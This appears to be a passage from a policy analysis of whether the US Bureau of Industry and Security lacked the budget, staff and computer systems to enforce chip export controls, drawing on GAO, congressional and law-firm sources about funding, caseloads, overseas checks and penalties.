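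The subcommittee took this from a letter BIS sent it in May 2024, so it is the bureau's own claim and not independent confirmation. The letter does clarify that the bureau meant its budget was flat after inflation, which Estevez had left vague.

Much of the gap between the two findings comes from the ICTS office, which GAO counted in the bureau's total. BIS used $26 million of its FY2023 increase for that office. Excluding that money, the FY2024 budget was about $165 million, and the inflation-adjusted increase since FY2013 falls from 52% to roughly 32%. FY2013 was also a low starting point, because Congress took back $8.2 million that year. Adding that amount to the FY2013 budget cuts the increase further, to about 21%.

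The rest of the gap would have to come from the years before GAO's figures begin. If core funding has been flat since 2010, it must have fallen by about 18% after inflation between 2010 and 2013. That is possible, but the subcommittee did not publish the bureau's calculation. In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Wolf (2023) told the House that the budget had grown "materially" during the first Trump administration. Wolf ran Export Administration under President Obama and wanted BIS to get far more money, so he had no reason to exaggerate its past increases.

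Core funding grew by between 21% and 32% after inflation from FY2013 to FY2024, so "flat" is too strong a description for the years with public figures. The record better supports Estevez's broader claim that funding lagged behind workload. In the ten years to 2023, licence applications rose by 53% and yearly additions to the Entity List by 151%.

### Staff and workload

Estevez's claim that staff numbers stayed flat is right about licensing but wrong about enforcement. According to GAO, BIS had 182 more funded positions in FY2024 than in FY2013, 104 of them in the ICTS office. Export Administration, which handles licensing, gained one position over that period, while Export Enforcement gained 76.

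Dividing GAO's workload figures by its staffing figures gives a rough idea of how much work there was per position:

| | FY2013 | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (FY2023) | +53% |
| Export Administration positions | 217 | 218 (FY2024) | +0.5% |
| **Applications per position** | **114** | **174** | **+52%** |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (FY2023) | +46% |
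| Export Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 (FY2024) | +44% |
| **Checks per position** | **6.0** | **6.1** | **+1%** |

The later workload figures are for FY2023 and the later staffing figures are for FY2024, so the ratios are approximate. They also leave out how long each task takes, and many people in Export Administration write rules or study imports instead of reviewing applications. Some of the unit's other work shrank, with requests to classify goods falling by a third and reviews of which agency controls an item falling by 84%. But if applications became more complex, as Estevez said, the burden on each licensing officer grew by more than 52%.

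The steady number of checks per position is weaker evidence that enforcement had enough people. Licence applications measure demand because companies decide how many to submit, whereas BIS decides how many checks to make and is limited by its officers' time. The ratio shows that the number of checks kept up with staffing, but the need for checks may have grown much faster. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that exports subject to its licence requirements had risen by about 126% since 2014.

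Estevez's statement that licensing had "doubled or more" depends on the starting year. The bureau told the subcommittee in a letter that licences rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023, whereas GAO's figures show a 53% increase from 2013. Applications were higher in FY2021 (41,446 by Wolf's count) than in FY2023. Most of the growth therefore came before Estevez arrived, and any increase in the licensing burden during his term must have come mainly from harder cases.

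BIS also had not filled every position it had money for. About 9% of its positions were vacant at the end of FY2024, including 14 in Export Administration and 19 in Export Enforcement. Filling them would have helped, but Export Administration would have needed about 332 positions, 114 more than it had, to get back to 114 applications per position.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that license processing has since slowed on average, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. This fits Estevez's view that licensing depends on having enough staff, although new leadership and policy changes may also have slowed decisions.

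### Reach abroad and caseloads

In 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places: Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Taiwan, Turkey, Singapore, Hong Kong, mainland China and India. It also had an analyst in Canada. For countries outside these officers' regions, the bureau relied on Sentinel teams, pairs of agents who fly in and make 25 to 30 checks in a week. The Sentinel programme had no budget line of its own. BIS officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they could check buyers in each of these countries only every two to three years.

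The subcommittee's best example is about ordinary chips that ended up in Russian weapons. Exports to Armenia by four large American chipmakers were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but only five were in Armenia and none were in neighbouring Georgia. The subcommittee blamed a lack of resources, but one Sentinel team could have made 25 checks in Armenia in a week, so the bureau's choice of where to send people also mattered.

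More money did extend the bureau's reach. Matthew Axelrod, Estevez's head of enforcement, told the House that the Ukraine supplemental appropriation had helped BIS station officers in Finland and Taiwan (Axelrod 2023, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II*).

Money was not the main obstacle to checks in China. A classified 2004 agreement with Beijing allows only one full-time American officer to carry them out, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. US officials must request a check within 180 days of shipment, and arranging one can take more than 100 days. Between 2016 and 2021, BIS averaged 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licences were active.

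The Chinese government then allowed no checks for more than two years, until BIS announced in October 2022 that it would restrict companies whose checks Beijing delayed. BIS completed over 130 checks in the following year, according to Axelrod. The资 policy change achieved this when a bigger budget could not have, although 130 checks would still cover only about 3% of 4,000 licences.

The clearest sign that enforcement was overloaded comes from after Estevez left. In its FY2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that its agents were handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. Elsewhere in the request, it gave 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. It did not explain why its own two figures differed.

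An agency asking for money has a reason to present its caseload as heavy, and the average may overstate how busy agents are if they keep many small cases open. Still, the gap with the other agencies is large. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators, fewer than the 200 agents Estevez mentioned in 2022, and wanted 193 more. If the new agents opened no additional cases, hiring them would have cut the average from 23 cases per investigator to about ten, still at the top of the other agencies' range.

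### Computer systems

Estevez's complaint about computers has the best support, because outsiders examined the systems. In 2022, Gregory Allen and two colleagues at CSIS reported that analysts did most of their work with Google searches and an old version of Microsoft Excel. Staff estimated that they spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked for a demonstration in August 2024 and found the same problems. BIS had built its core systems in 2006 and patched them since. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the results to spreadsheets and combine them by hand. Software couldn't search the text inside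 case files, so investigators had to open each document separately.

These faults directly affect chip controls because a smuggler can set up a new company with a slightly different name, and this system is poor at linking similar names.

BIS officials estimated that modernising the technology and hiring the staff to run it would cost $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million at once. The CSIS paper had proposed $25 million a year for five years. Both figures are far above the $3.5 million that the administration requested for computer systems in FY2025, so it never asked Congress to fund a full replacement. More money for BIS would not fix every problem. BIS officials told GAO that the Department of Defense, which owns the classified review system, was responsible for improving how it shares information.

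### Whether BIS made good use of what it had

Critics in Congress argued that the bureau's attitude was a bigger problem than its budget. Under its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a 90-day review of BIS. Former officials quoted in it said the bureau saw itself more as a promoter of exports than as a guardian of national security. One of the review's examples is the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC. McCaul asked the Commerce Department to put the company on the Entity List in 2021, when he was the committee's ranking Republican, and BIS took nearly two years to do so.

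Two witnesses had made the same case at the May 2023 hearing where Wolf testified. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, wanted "a complete culture shift on the licensing side", Export Compliance Daily reported. She said enforcement officials already took a harder line. Her criticism therefore supports changing how BIS decides licences, but not denying it enforcement agents.

The House review also cites the bureau's high approval rate, nearly 90% for controlled exports to China in 2021. Wolf had already said in his 2023 testimony, like Estevez, that such rates are high because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. He also said that Defense, State and Energy can all appeal against a licence they oppose. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of a lenient culture. The delay in the YMTC case is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain by workload alone when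 a senior member of Congress had named the company.

Even so, the reviewers accepted part of Estevez's argument. They said BIS had severely outdated technology and a severe lack of China specialists and linguists. One former official said that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when they worked there. The reviewers blamed BIS for not prioritising such hires, but they also suggested charging fees for some licences to pay for enforcement.

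The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed both Congress and the bureau. It found that BIS could require chip companies to adopt specific safeguards against diversion but relied on voluntary guidance. From the start of FY2022 to May 2024, the bureau reviewed the export compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies. The bureau had also never charged a company for ignoring a high probability that a sale would break the rules, although the law treats doing so as a knowing violation. It had not imposed the larger fines that Axelrod promised in January 2024.

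Some, but not all, of these steps would need more staff, especially if BIS reviewed every company's plan itself. The subcommittee suggested that BIS could make companies hire independent reviewers, as the government already requires of money transfer businesses.

Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which might suggest that the bureau had enough people all along. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reports that Export Enforcement had $87 million in FY2025, almost the same as the year before. Congress did not provide the larger FY2026 budget until January 2026, so new agents cannot explain the increase.

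In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $95 million, or 29% of the year's total penalties. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to a Chinese military university and other listed parties, according to BIS. It also agreed to a criminal penalty of about $117 million, including forfeiture. The total in the BIS *FY 2025 Annual Report* combines civil and criminal penalties, so Cadence's share may be larger than 29%. The 2025 total should not include the $252.5 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, because BIS announced it on 11 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

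Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* dates Cadence's conduct from 2015 to early 2021. Agents working under Estevez probably did much of the investigation, and the new administration announced the result. But the settlement also supports the Senate investigators' criticism. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) shows that the settlement relied on the "high probability" standard, which BIS had been able to use for years.

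Yearly penalty totals are also a poor measure of whether enforcement has enough staff. In April 2023, under Estevez, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. Penalties went from at least $300 million in 2023 to $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, without similar swings in staffing. Seagate had said publicly in September 2020 that it was still selling to Huawei, so BIS did not need to uncover a hidden network. Finding chip smugglers who use shell companies takes much more investigation.

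### How much more BIS needed

Estevez's argument is weakest on the size of the shortage. BIS last studied its bureau-wide workload in 2016, and GAO found no mention of the resulting plan in budget requests after FY2017. BIS officials said unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. They gave GAO no analysis showing how they arrived at the number of positions they requested each year.

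In March 2024 officials prepared an assessment that called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. They told GAO they had used a staffing model but did not provide it when auditors asked for the underlying analysis. GAO left the proposed numbers out of its report because BIS called them highly preliminary. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS needed a long-term workforce plan.

The licensing figures are good evidence of a shortage, even though BIS had no plan. Estevez had nearly three years to produce one, and without it Congress could not tell whether BIS needed 50 more people or 500.

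In 2024, the bureau gave the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations a proposal for about $75 million more each year, plus a one-time $100 million for technology. The yearly sum was more than twice the $32.4 million increase the president requested for FY2025. BIS officials told GAO that they often cut their budget requests substantially because of legal limits on spending, so those requests were lower than what the bureau thought it needed.

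Wolf went further and called for at least doubling the budget. He pointed out that as rules become more complicated, BIS has to answer more questions from companies, hold more talks with allies and find more engineers, who can earn higher salaries in industry. He also said that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate whether any of its controls worked. These are good reasons for a larger budget, but he did not show that they justify doubling it.

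The workload figures support a smaller increase for licensing. Export Administration cost about $340,000 per position in FY2024, so the 114 extra positions needed to restore the 2013 ratio would cost about $39 million a year, or 20% of the bureau's $191 million budget. This estimate excludes agents and computers, and it assumes that an application takes no longer to review than it did in 2013. If the average application now takes twice as long, Export Administration would need about 660 positions, three times as many as it has. BIS could narrow this range by recording how many hours its officers spend on each type of case.

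The ideal measure of enforcement would be how many controlled chips get past the controls. In July 2026 Kessler told the House that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over an alleged scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. He valued the scheme at several billion dollars. If the charges are true, one network moved goods worth many times the bureau's annual budget.

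This scheme shows that smuggling can be large enough to justify much more spending on enforcement. It does not show how much smuggling there is in total, or whether more agents would have stopped the scheme sooner. Even a reliable count of smuggled chips would not settle the second question, because some would have got through at any realistic staffing level. To measure the effect of more staff, BIS would need to know how many more shipments it catches after adding an officer or a team of agents in a particular region.
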